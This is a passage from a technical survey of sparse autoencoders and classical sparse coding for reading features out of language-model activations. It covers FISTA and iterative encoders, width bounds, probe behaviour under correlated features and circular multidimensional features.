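With the true dictionary, FISTA succeeded at every size from 50 to 10,000 features. Its average correlation with the true codes was at least 0.95 on familiar combinations and at least 0.83 on new ones. A classifier trained on its codes detected a high value of the first feature with about 97% accuracy on new combinations, so new combinations do not by themselves cause failure. FISTA started to succeed when the width reached about 2k ln(m/k), close to the basis pursuit threshold given earlier.

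With learned dictionaries, the results depended on the number of features. With up to 500 features, the classical method reached 92% accuracy on new combinations, compared with 83% for the linear probe. At 10,000 features, the correlation between its codes and the true codes fell to about 0.3. It did about equally badly on familiar and new combinations, which suggests that the problem was a poor dictionary rather than a reliance on familiar pairs. The SAEs' codes did not consistently improve on the raw activations at any size.

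More data did not help the SAEs either. With 100 features in 47 dimensions, the classical method's correlation rose from about 0.5 to 0.98 as the number of samples grew from 100 to 1,000. The ReLU and Top-K SAEs stayed between 0.35 and 0.45 even with 100,000 samples, and the JumpReLU SAE fell from about 0.45 to below 0.1.

### Wrong directions or weak inference

To find out which part of an SAE fails, Barin-Pacela and colleagues kept its learned dictionary and replaced its encoder with FISTA. The main problem appears to be the dictionary. At 5,000 features, FISTA with the best penalty raised the correlation for ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs from about 0.25 to at most 0.4, but FISTA with the true dictionary reached 0.95. The average cosine between learned and true directions was only 0.2 to 0.35. The ReLU SAE also activated about 120 latents when 10 features were active, and fewer than 1% of those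 latents were correct.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues conclude that the dictionary is the bottleneck and that inference matters less. These numbers support that conclusion for the large problems, where the learned directions are mostly wrong and no decoder can recover the right features from them.

On the small problems, by contrast, inference was the weaker part, much as O'Neill and colleagues would predict. At 100 features, the Top-K SAE's directions had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true ones, and FISTA on that dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations. Yet only about half of the latents chosen by the SAE's own encoder were correct. The paper is inconsistent about how far this extends. Its main text says that replacing the encoder doesn't help, while an appendix reports consistent gains, largest on new combinations. One passage says that the Top-K SAE's advantage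 disappears at scale, but a figure caption reports cosines above 0.9 at every size. If the caption is right, the paper's main conclusion doesn't hold for Top-K SAEs.

The two explanations are also compatible. An SAE learns its directions from the codes its encoder produces, so a weak encoder can cause a bad dictionary. Replacing the encoder after training can't repair the dictionary. O'Neill and colleagues found that a stronger encoder came with better directions, which is consistent with the encoder affecting the dictionary.

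Classical dictionary learning may have failed at scale simply because each feature occurred too rarely in the training data. The experiments that varied the number of features always used 5,000 training samples. With 10 active features per sample, each of 10,000 features occurs about five times in that data, while each of 100 features occurs about 500 times. The test of larger samples covered only 100 features, for which 1,000 samples, or 100 occurrences per feature, were enough. We don't know whether the classical method would also work for 10,000 features with 100 occurrences each, but testing this would take little compute. In the running example, a million tokens would provide that many occurrences if all features were equally common.

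Starting the classical method from an SAE's dictionary can still reduce the number of rounds it needs. At 100 features, the method took about 50 rounds to reach a correlation of 0.94 from random directions, and about 5 from the Top-K SAE's dictionary. This advantage disappeared at 5,000 features and above.

### Tests on Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B

Nobody knows the true directions in real language models, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues compared how well each method's codes support text classification. They trained a classifier on the codes for each of eight datasets, covering topics such as product reviews, news and programming languages, and repeated everything with three random seeds.

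| Average test accuracy over eight datasets (%) | Classical dictionary learning | SAE | Probe on raw activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, layer 4, 2,048 latents | 92.38 | 92.21 | 92.21 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12, 16,384 latents | 95.79 | 94.63 | 95.62 |

On Gemma-2-2B, the classical method beat the Top-K SAE on all eight datasets, by 0.3 to 2.2 percentage points, and beat the raw probe on six. Its advantage over the SAE looks real, but its advantage over the raw probe is tiny. On Pythia-70M, that advantage amounts to about two of the 1,000 test examples in each dataset.

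These tests show that classical sparse coding is practical with 16,384 latents. They provide little evidence about the main claim, because the test texts resemble the training texts. Barin-Pacela and colleagues point out that no public natural-language benchmark withholds known combinations of concepts. A method can also classify well without recovering the correct codes. In the synthetic experiments with 10,000 features, the linear probe separated high from low values of the first feature well on new combinations, even though its estimates of all the features had an average correlation below 0.1 with the true codes.

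### Encoders that refine their estimate in steps

O'Neill and colleagues' theorem covers a single pass, so an obvious remedy is to let the encoder take several steps. In 2025, Valérie Costa and colleagues introduced the matching-pursuit SAE, which builds matching pursuit into the encoder and trains the dictionary through all the steps. Unlike orthogonal matching pursuit, it never revises the value of a latent it has already chosen.

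Vompa proposes an alternative called IHT-SAE, after iterative hard thresholding. It starts from the output of a Top-K encoder. Each step then computes the residual, adds to every latent a multiple of its direction's inner product with that residual, and keeps the k largest values. Later steps can drop a wrongly chosen latent, and the number of steps doesn't depend on k.

Both methods find green in the example where the one-pass encoder failed. With red at 1 and green at 0.3, the first pass gives red 0.85 and leaves a residual of (0, 0.26). Green's inner product with this residual is 0.225, and blue's is −0.225. The matching-pursuit encoder therefore adds green at 0.225 and stops, with the correct support but slightly low values. With a step size of 1, the IHT update gives the same result after one step. Two more steps bring red to 0.96 and green to 0.28, and further steps bring the values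 closer to 1 and 0.3.

Vompa trained these encoders on the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with 32 active latents per activation. One measure is how much the model's loss rises when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activation.

| Encoder | Rise in loss, CLIP | Rise in loss, Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| Top-K, one pass | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 steps | 0.029 | 0.098 |
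| IHT-SAE, 8 steps | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 steps | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, both kinds of refinement cut the rise by half or more. On Qwen3-4B, only matching pursuit clearly helped, and longer IHT runs made things worse. Vompa attributes this to a few latents in the language model that have extremely large values. Matching pursuit removes these one at a time before it looks for the weaker ones, while IHT adjusts all the latents together. This explanation is plausible because greedy methods like matching pursuit are known to do well when the active values fall off steeply. The share of variance explained did not help compare the methods on Qwen3-4B because it was about 99.9% for all of them.

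A smaller rise in loss means a better reconstruction, and better reconstruction doesn't guarantee better directions.

### Good scores with the wrong directions

An SAE can lower its training loss by moving its latents away from the true features. Suppose two features have perpendicular directions and values of 0 or 1, and each occurs alone on 30% of tokens and both occur together on 40%. An SAE with two latents, one of them active per token, has an average squared error of 0.4 if its latents match the features, because it misses one feature whenever both occur. If the second latent moves halfway between the two directions, the SAE makes errors only on tokens with the second feature alone, and the average falls to 0.15. Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026), in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*, describe a general trade-off between reconstruction and recovering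 the true features when the number of active latents is fixed.

Allowing more active latents doesn't necessarily help if the SAE penalises the sum of their values. When two features occur together, representing them with two separate unit-length latents incurs a penalty of 2, while one extra latent for the pair incurs only √2. The separate latents are then inactive on exactly the tokens where both features occur.

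Building knowledge about the data into the loss can make training more likely to find the true dictionary. An ordinary SAE treats each patch of an image as independent of its neighbours. Mencattini and colleagues add a loss term that favours similar codes in neighbouring patches, and they keep a separate part of the code for local detail. On synthetic data with known directions, this method recovered concepts better in 288 of 300 settings. On a real image model, reconstruction got somewhat worse, as one would expect if the dictionary that reconstructs best is not the true one.

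*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares fully trained SAEs with SAEs whose encoder or decoder weights stay frozen at random values while the rest trains. Replacing a model's activations with the frozen SAEs' reconstructions harmed its predictions only modestly more than using those of fully trained SAEs. A version whose decoder directions could move slightly from their random starting points matched fully trained ReLU SAEs and sometimes beat them. In classification with the five best latents for each task, the frozen versions trailed fully trained SAEs by only 3–8%.

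The comparison seems to discredit these scores more than the SAEs, because the scores are too easy to achieve. Someone who uses labels to pick five latents out of thousands will find some useful ones even if all the directions are random. Shi and colleagues cite a similar result from 2021, in which the examples that most strongly activated a random direction formed a coherent pattern about as often as those for a trained neuron. But without these scores, SAEs lack the evidence that people usually offer for them.

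Synthetic data let us compare learned directions with the true ones. Among 100 random directions in 47 dimensions, the best match for a given direction typically has a cosine of about 0.37. The Top-K SAE averages 0.93 at that size, so training can find true directions in small problems. For 5,000 features, the rule 2k ln(m/k) gives a width of about 124, where the best random match would have a cosine of about 0.3. If Barin-Pacela and colleagues used that width, their reported cosines of 0.2 to 0.35 are no better than chance.

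On real models, we can run a weaker check by training two SAEs on the same data and comparing the directions they learn. If the activations determined the dictionary and training found it, the directions would be the same up to order and scale. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose found that such SAEs learn different features.

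## Do language models meet the conditions of the bounds?

The bounds assume sparse codes, feature directions that overlap little, and an unexplained part that is small or at least random. The per-input guarantees for randomly drawn active features also assume that features activate independently. Nobody can check these assumptions directly, because nobody knows a language model's true features. The closest substitutes for those features come from the SAEs that companies publish for their models and from probes trained on labelled text.

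### Active features per token

Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a suite of SAEs for the Gemma 3 language models. Its dictionaries have 16,000 to a million latents, with 10, 50, 100 or 150 active on an average token (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Alibaba released a suite for its Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models (*Qwen-Scope*, 2026). These SAEs keep 50 or 100 latents per token, and most of the dictionaries have 16 latents per dimension, according to the summary *Qwen-Scope SAEs Unlock Actionable LLM Internals*. The running example, with 100 of a million features active, is therefore within the range of public SAEs.

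These counts are settings of the SAE. A Top-K SAE keeps exactly the number of latents its designer chose. The Gemma SAEs are trained with a penalty that grows with the squared difference between the number of active latents and a target, so training pushes the count toward the target from above or below. Google's model card *gemma scope 2 4b it* shows that users then pick an SAE by a label such as "l0_small". McDougall and colleagues add a second penalty on latents that are active too often, and a strong version removed every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. If the model has features that common, SAEs trained with the strong penalty can't represent them as single latents.

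Researchers also choose the dictionary size. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) tests GPT-2 SAEs of many sizes on eight datasets, measuring how well the best single latent predicts a known property of a text. The best size varied by dataset.

There is some evidence for the assumption of a sparse code. In *Measuring Feature Sparsity in Language Models*, Deng, Tao and Benton (2023) developed metrics that correctly predict the sparsity of synthetic data, then applied them to language models. Sparse sums of directions fitted the models' activations much better than they fitted control data, and the first and last layers looked sparsest. These results do not establish a value of k.

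*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* offers newer evidence, from two models that turn a whole text into one vector. If true features exist, larger SAEs should keep the common ones that smaller SAEs found and add rarer ones. About 70% of the features in SAEs with 4,000 latents had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,000 latents. SAEs trained on different kinds of text shared 26–59% of their features, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. I find this encouraging, given how much SAEs can differ between two training runs on the same data. But these comparisons test whether the directions are stable, not whether they satisfy the one-sided form of restricted isometry that the theory assumes.

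### The two width laws for three models

Qwen3.5-9B has the same width as the running example, 4,096, according to the model card *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for browsing SAEs, lists the model's Qwen-Scope dictionaries at 64k latents. *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, an individual developer's release, lists a width of 5,120 for Qwen3.8-27B and 40,960 latents, 50 of them active. Gemma 3 27B has a width of 5,376, and its largest dictionaries come with three targets for the number of active latents.

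| Model and width | m | k | k ln(m/k) | (k²/ln k) ln(m/k) | Proven minimum width for dedicated probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 | 360 | 4,600 | 2,200 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, 4,096 | 65,536 | 100 | 650 | 14,000 | 7,500 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 5,120 | 40,960 | 50 | 340 | 4,300 | 2,100 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 5,376 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 120 | 500 | 80 |
| Gemma 3 27B, 5,376 | 1,000,000 | 50 | 500 | 6,300 | 2,400 |
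| Gemma 3 27B, 5,376 | 1,000,000 | 150 | 1,300 | 40,000 | 21,000 |

The two columns with logarithms leave out unknown constants, so their values are only orders of magnitude. The last column comes from the earlier rank argument, which has no unknown constant. That argument applies to thresholded probes that must work for every set of k features with values 0 or 1.

For joint decoding, the formula gives a count of at most a quarter of the layer's width. With a constant above 4, the count for Gemma with 150 active latents would exceed the width, but the basis pursuit rule for random matrices gives a count of about 1,880, which corresponds to a constant of 1.4. All three layers are therefore wide enough for joint decoding of a typical code if their dictionaries behave like random ones.

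The formula for dedicated probes gives values from a tenth of the width to seven times the width. At k = 50 the value is so close to d that the missing constant determines whether the number of probes is above or below d. The theorem behind the formula doesn't cover most of the table. With a tolerance of 1/2, it requires m to exceed 20k³, which is true only for k = 10. Garg and colleagues consider this restriction minor because they have in mind a k of order log m. In these dictionaries ln m is between 11 and 14, well below the usual k of 50 to 150.

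The rank argument shows that no dictionary of the stated size can provide working dedicated probes for every set of features in Qwen3.5-9B at k = 100 or in Gemma 3 27B at k = 150. For Gemma's layer at k = 10, a suitable dictionary exists. The polynomial design from the section on yes-or-no readings, with cubics modulo 73, fits 28 million directions into 5,329 dimensions. No two directions overlap by more than 3/73, so ten active features with values of at most 1 interfere by at most 30/73, or about 0.41. The answer for Gemma's layer therefore depends on which of its published SAEs is used to set k.

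For typical sets, assuming random directions, values all equal to 1 and a threshold of 1/2 gives an estimate with no unknown constants. Under these assumptions, dedicated probes would give about 45 false alarms per token for Qwen3.5-9B at k = 100, about 1,400 per token for Gemma 3 27B at k = 150, and roughly one per hundred tokens for Qwen3.8-27B at k = 50. A modest change in k determines whether the probes are useful for listing the active features.

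### The unexplained part

If we pick the SAE with ten active latents, whatever those latents fail to reconstruct, including other features, moves into the unexplained part e, where it still disturbs every reading. McDougall and colleagues found that reconstruction improves with more active latents and with larger dictionaries.

Their main measure is the fraction of variance unexplained, which is the squared reconstruction error divided by the error from always predicting the average activation. This fraction can understate the error on smaller features. Vompa reports that the values of active features in language models fall off steeply, so a few large ones can dominate the variance. If they make up 99% of it, an unexplained 0.1% of the total is equal to a tenth of the remaining variance.

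The fraction also doesn't show whether the missing part matters for the model's predictions. Each layer's two main components, attention and the MLP, add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream. In Gemma 3, the fraction was roughly the same for SAEs on attention outputs, MLP outputs and the residual stream, but the residual-stream SAEs consistently caused a larger rise in loss.

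Suppose a fifth of the squared length of the running example's activation is unexplained and behaves like random noise. By the earlier bound of Fletcher and colleagues, exact recovery then requires every active feature to account for at least 0.14% of the squared length. A hundred equal features would account for 0.8% each, so exact recovery is ruled out if any active feature's value is less than a bit over 40% of the typical value.

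Real errors are probably less random than that. McDougall and colleagues note that SAEs completely miss some features that wider SAEs capture, and a missing feature adds the same direction to e each time it is active. The error also depends on the text used to train the SAE. The developer of the Qwen3.8-27B SAEs reports that an earlier checkpoint, trained on less code, reconstructed the model's reasoning text better than the final version. The noise results that assume independent errors are therefore optimistic for activations.

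### Overlap and clusters

Guha (2026), in *Representational Capacity*, measured overlaps in dozens of open models, using token embeddings (the vectors a model assigns to the entries of its vocabulary) as a stand-in for feature directions. The models fell into two classes. In the first, the overlaps cluster tightly around zero, and their mean plus two standard deviations is below 0.1, mostly 0.09 or less. In the second, that sum is above 0.2, and the mean overlap is typically between 0.1 and 0.9. Most models in the second class use the same matrix to read tokens in and to predict them.

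Even the tighter class can be less spread out than random directions, which would give 0.03 on Guha's measure at width 4,096. The distributions are also shifted slightly to the positive side. Random overlaps mostly cancel, but a mean overlap of 0.02 adds up to 2 over 100 active features with value 1, twice the signal of a single feature. A probe can avoid this if it is perpendicular to the component that all the directions share. Guha hypothesizes that feature directions overlap as much as embeddings do, but nobody has confirmed this.

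The distributions also have a long tail of similar pairs, such as "cat" and "cats". SAE directions cluster similarly. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies of language models in which related features lie close together. Random dictionaries have no such clusters, and their coherence in the running example is only about 0.11.

The standard guarantee for basis pursuit doesn't apply if even one pair of directions is too close. If two unit directions have cosine c, the code with value 1 on one and −1 on the other has squared length 2, while the activation it produces has squared length 2 − 2c. The ratio is 1 − c, so the restricted isometry constant δ₂ is at least c, and δ₂ₖ can't be smaller than δ₂. The guarantee requires δ₂ₖ to be below √2 − 1, or about 0.414, which rules out any dictionary with two directions at a cosine of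 0.5.

Recovery can still work on most tokens, because the guarantee covers every possible code and the close pair affects only a few. But noise makes the two features harder to tell apart. At a cosine of 0.9, the noise variance in the least-squares value of either feature is 1/(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 5.3 times what it would be for perpendicular directions. A decoder may then report "cats" instead of "cat", which counts as a wrong support in the theorems but would matter little to many users.

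### A probe for one of two correlated features

Clusters often contain features that occur together, which also breaks the assumption of independent activation. The effect on a trained probe is easy to derive for two features, such as "Christmas" and "December".

Give them perpendicular unit directions a₁ and a₂. Measure their values z₁ and z₂ from their averages, and let each have variance v and their correlation be ρ. All the other active features add a background with variance s² in every direction, unrelated to either value. The least-squares probe b minimises the average of (b·x − z₁)². Only the parts of x along a₁ and a₂ carry information about z₁, so b = β₁a₁ + β₂a₂. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

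(v + s²)β₁ + ρvβ₂ = v

ρvβ₁ + (v + s²)β₂ = ρv,

and solving these equations gives the weight on December relative to the weight on Christmas:

β₂/β₁ = ρt / (1 + t − ρ²), with t = s²/v.

In superposition there is always a background, which makes the reading along Christmas unreliable, so December provides extra evidence about Christmas. If there were no background, t would be zero and the probe would put no weight on December, however strong the correlation (as long as it is below 1). In the running example, s² is 100/4,096, or 0.024. If Christmas has the value 1 on one token in 10,000, v is about 0.0001 and t is about 244, so the relative weight on December is almost exactly ρ.

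People usually train probes on balanced data, where half the examples contain the feature. Then v is 1/4 and t is about 0.1, which reduces the weight on December unless the correlation is very high. The following figures are for balanced data with values of 0 or 1 and a threshold halfway between those values.

| Training examples where the features agree | Relative weight on December | Error where they agree | Error where they differ |
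|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (no correlation) | 0 | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| 90% | 0.17 | 0.01% | 0.4% |
| 95% | 0.31 | 0.003% | 1.7% |
| 99% | 0.70 | 0.0004% | 21% |
| 100% | 1 | 0.0003% | 50% |

When the two features agree in 99% of the training examples, the probe is right on 99.8% of the training data, but it misses Christmas about one time in five on texts about Christmas in July. When the features always agree, it does even better in training but no better than chance on those texts. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because the probe already has the weights that unlimited data would give it. Adding examples where the two features differ helps because it lowers ρ.

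This weakens only the per-input guarantees, since the worst-case bounds cover every combination of features. The failures on unseen feature combinations in the previous section are the extreme case, where the features never occurred separately in the training examples.

### Probes on raw activations and on SAE latents

An SAE might help here, since it could give Christmas and December separate latents. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, mainly with activations from Gemma 2 9B. The tasks range from spotting front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence implies another. For each task, they picked the latents whose average activations differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128 of them, and trained a classifier on those. They compared these classifiers with five standard methods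 applied to the raw activations, including logistic regression.

They tested whether adding SAE probes to the standard methods improves performance when validation data is used to choose between methods. With plenty of balanced data, they chose the SAE probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding SAE probes also didn't improve average performance when training data was scarce (as few as two examples) or the classes were very unequal. With mislabelled data, where validation scores can't be trusted, they compared SAE probes directly with logistic regression and again found no advantage.

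The most relevant test used eight datasets that differed from the training data, for instance because they were in another language or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters. The SAE had 131,000 latents, with about 114 active per token. Probes on these latents often did worse than logistic regression on the raw activations.

Some of the chosen latents were only accidentally related to the task. For the task of detecting the phrase "living room", the top eight latents included one for mentions of living rooms and another for materials in scientific experiments. Kantamneni and colleagues had a language model rank the latents by relevance, then kept only the top-ranked one. On the shifted data, AUC (the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one) rose by 0.024 for this task and by 0.052 for another. For a third task, they concluded that the probe needed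 all eight latents.

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports a more favourable result. It trains a classifier on data where the wanted attribute is correlated with an unwanted one, then removes up to 50 SAE latents linked to the unwanted attribute. Removing them made the classifier more accurate on the wanted attribute, and the improvement generally grew as SAE training progressed. In the example above, this is like deleting the December component before applying the probe, which works if someone already knows that December is the problem.

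These results provide little evidence about joint decoding with the true dictionary. A raw probe can use the whole activation, while an SAE probe loses whatever is in e and depends on learned directions that may be wrong. Many of the tasks also may not correspond to a single feature.

A probe can have a high AUC and still be unreliable at detecting a rare feature. In the running example with equal values, a dedicated probe has an AUC of 0.999997, but about seven in eight of its alarms at threshold 1/2 are false.

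### When correlation helps

In the Christmas table, errors in cases where the features agree become less frequent as the correlation rises. Prieto and colleagues show that a network can arrange its feature directions to exploit this. They trained small autoencoders to compress lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in passages of Wikipedia text. The words are the true features, so their directions are known, and they are correlated as they are in real text.

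In the extreme case, the values of all m features vary within a d-dimensional subspace, so d linear readings determine every value, however many features are active. Interference is then proportional to the signal and adds to it. The word data only approximate this case, so the autoencoder also uses a ReLU and a negative bias to remove false alarms.

The learned directions for the twelve months formed a circle, as they do in language models, and the direction for "Christmas" pointed towards the months it occurs with. A passage containing "December" therefore raises the reading for "Christmas", while a passage containing all twelve months leaves it nearly unchanged because their contributions cancel. A linear decoder explained 98% of the variance of the month features, even though none of their directions were perpendicular.

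The autoencoder hardly reconstructed "Beatles" when it was the only active word, but in real passages the words around it improved the reconstruction in 81% of cases. That helps with typical text but not with detecting whether the word itself is present. Prieto and colleagues also note that interference aligns imperfectly with the signal when the correlations in new data differ from those in the training data.

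Language models may well do the same, because this arrangement needs smaller weights and their training usually penalises large ones. Giving each of 10,000 words a direction of length 1 requires a total squared weight of 10,000, while projecting onto the 1,000 most important dimensions of the data requires only 1,000. In the experiments, this penalty made semantic clusters more pronounced.

The finding affects the earlier limit on how much variance linear decoders can explain. That limit is d/m, or 0.41% in the running example, when features are uncorrelated and equally variable. When features are correlated, it is the share of variance in the d largest principal components, which could be far higher. In one of the autoencoders, with width 800, a linear decoder explained at least half the variance for the 522 most frequent words but not for 4,073 others. The requirement that dedicated probes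 work for every set of features is as strict as before, because it includes sets that never occur in text.

### Features that need more than one direction

The model x = Az gives each feature one direction and one value. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2025) looks for features that don't fit this model. It calls a multidimensional feature irreducible if no rotation and shift splits it into parts that are statistically independent, or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude could be two independent features, and a set of dog breeds could be many features that exclude each other. A point on a circle can't be split in either way, because each coordinate limits the values the other can take.

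An SAE has to approximate a circle with many separate directions, which should form a cluster. Engels and colleagues grouped SAE directions by cosine similarity, reconstructed the activations from each group alone, and measured how far each reconstruction was from splitting into lower-dimensional features. They found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2, and for days and months in Mistral 7B. Interventions on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B provided evidence that the models use them in calculations such as adding a number of days to a weekday.

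Features arranged in a circle violate the conditions for unique recovery. If the seven days of the week lie at equal angles in a plane, Monday and Wednesday at 1 each produce the same activation as Tuesday alone at about 1.25, so no decoder can distinguish the two codes, even with nonnegative values. In the models, the cluster has an additional dimension for intensity, which separates these two codes. But any four directions in three dimensions are linearly dependent, so two active features can still be ambiguous if values may be positive or negative. Neighbouring days also overlap heavily, with a cosine of 0.62.

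The obvious fix is to count the whole circle as one feature with two values. Engels and colleagues propose a version of superposition in which an activation is a sum of low-dimensional features in nearly perpendicular subspaces. The earlier proof for random probes adapts easily, with as many supports as before, but k active features with D dimensions each need nets in Dk dimensions instead of k. The number of readings is then of order k log(m/k) + Dk, which changes little if D is 2 or 3. Restricted isometry now has to hold for the subspaces, and researchers have to find out which directions belong to the same feature.

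Other quantities are not sparse. A city always has a latitude, for example, so it makes no sense to ask whether that feature is active. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to predict the relative positions of US cities, such as Seattle being north-west of Denver. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities they had not been trained on, with 98% of the variance explained. Keeping only the coordinate directions reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing them reduced it to 22%. If a layer contains c such quantities, they can take up as many as c dimensions and leave only d − c for the sparse features.

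Linear probes can still read a feature that lies on a circle in a plane, because they return its two coordinates. Shi and colleagues cite evidence that some quantities in language models follow curved paths through activation space, and say that nobody knows how common this is. A fully nonlinear code could be much more compact. Vompa gives the example of storing the k active values and a list of their positions, which takes only on the order of k numbers. A small error in a stored position would change which feature it refers to, and such a code would be hard to learn by gradient descent, so networks seem unlikely to use one. If a layer did, neither the k log(m/k) law nor the k² law would apply to it. The counting bound for yes-or-no readings would still hold, because it does not depend on how the features are stored.
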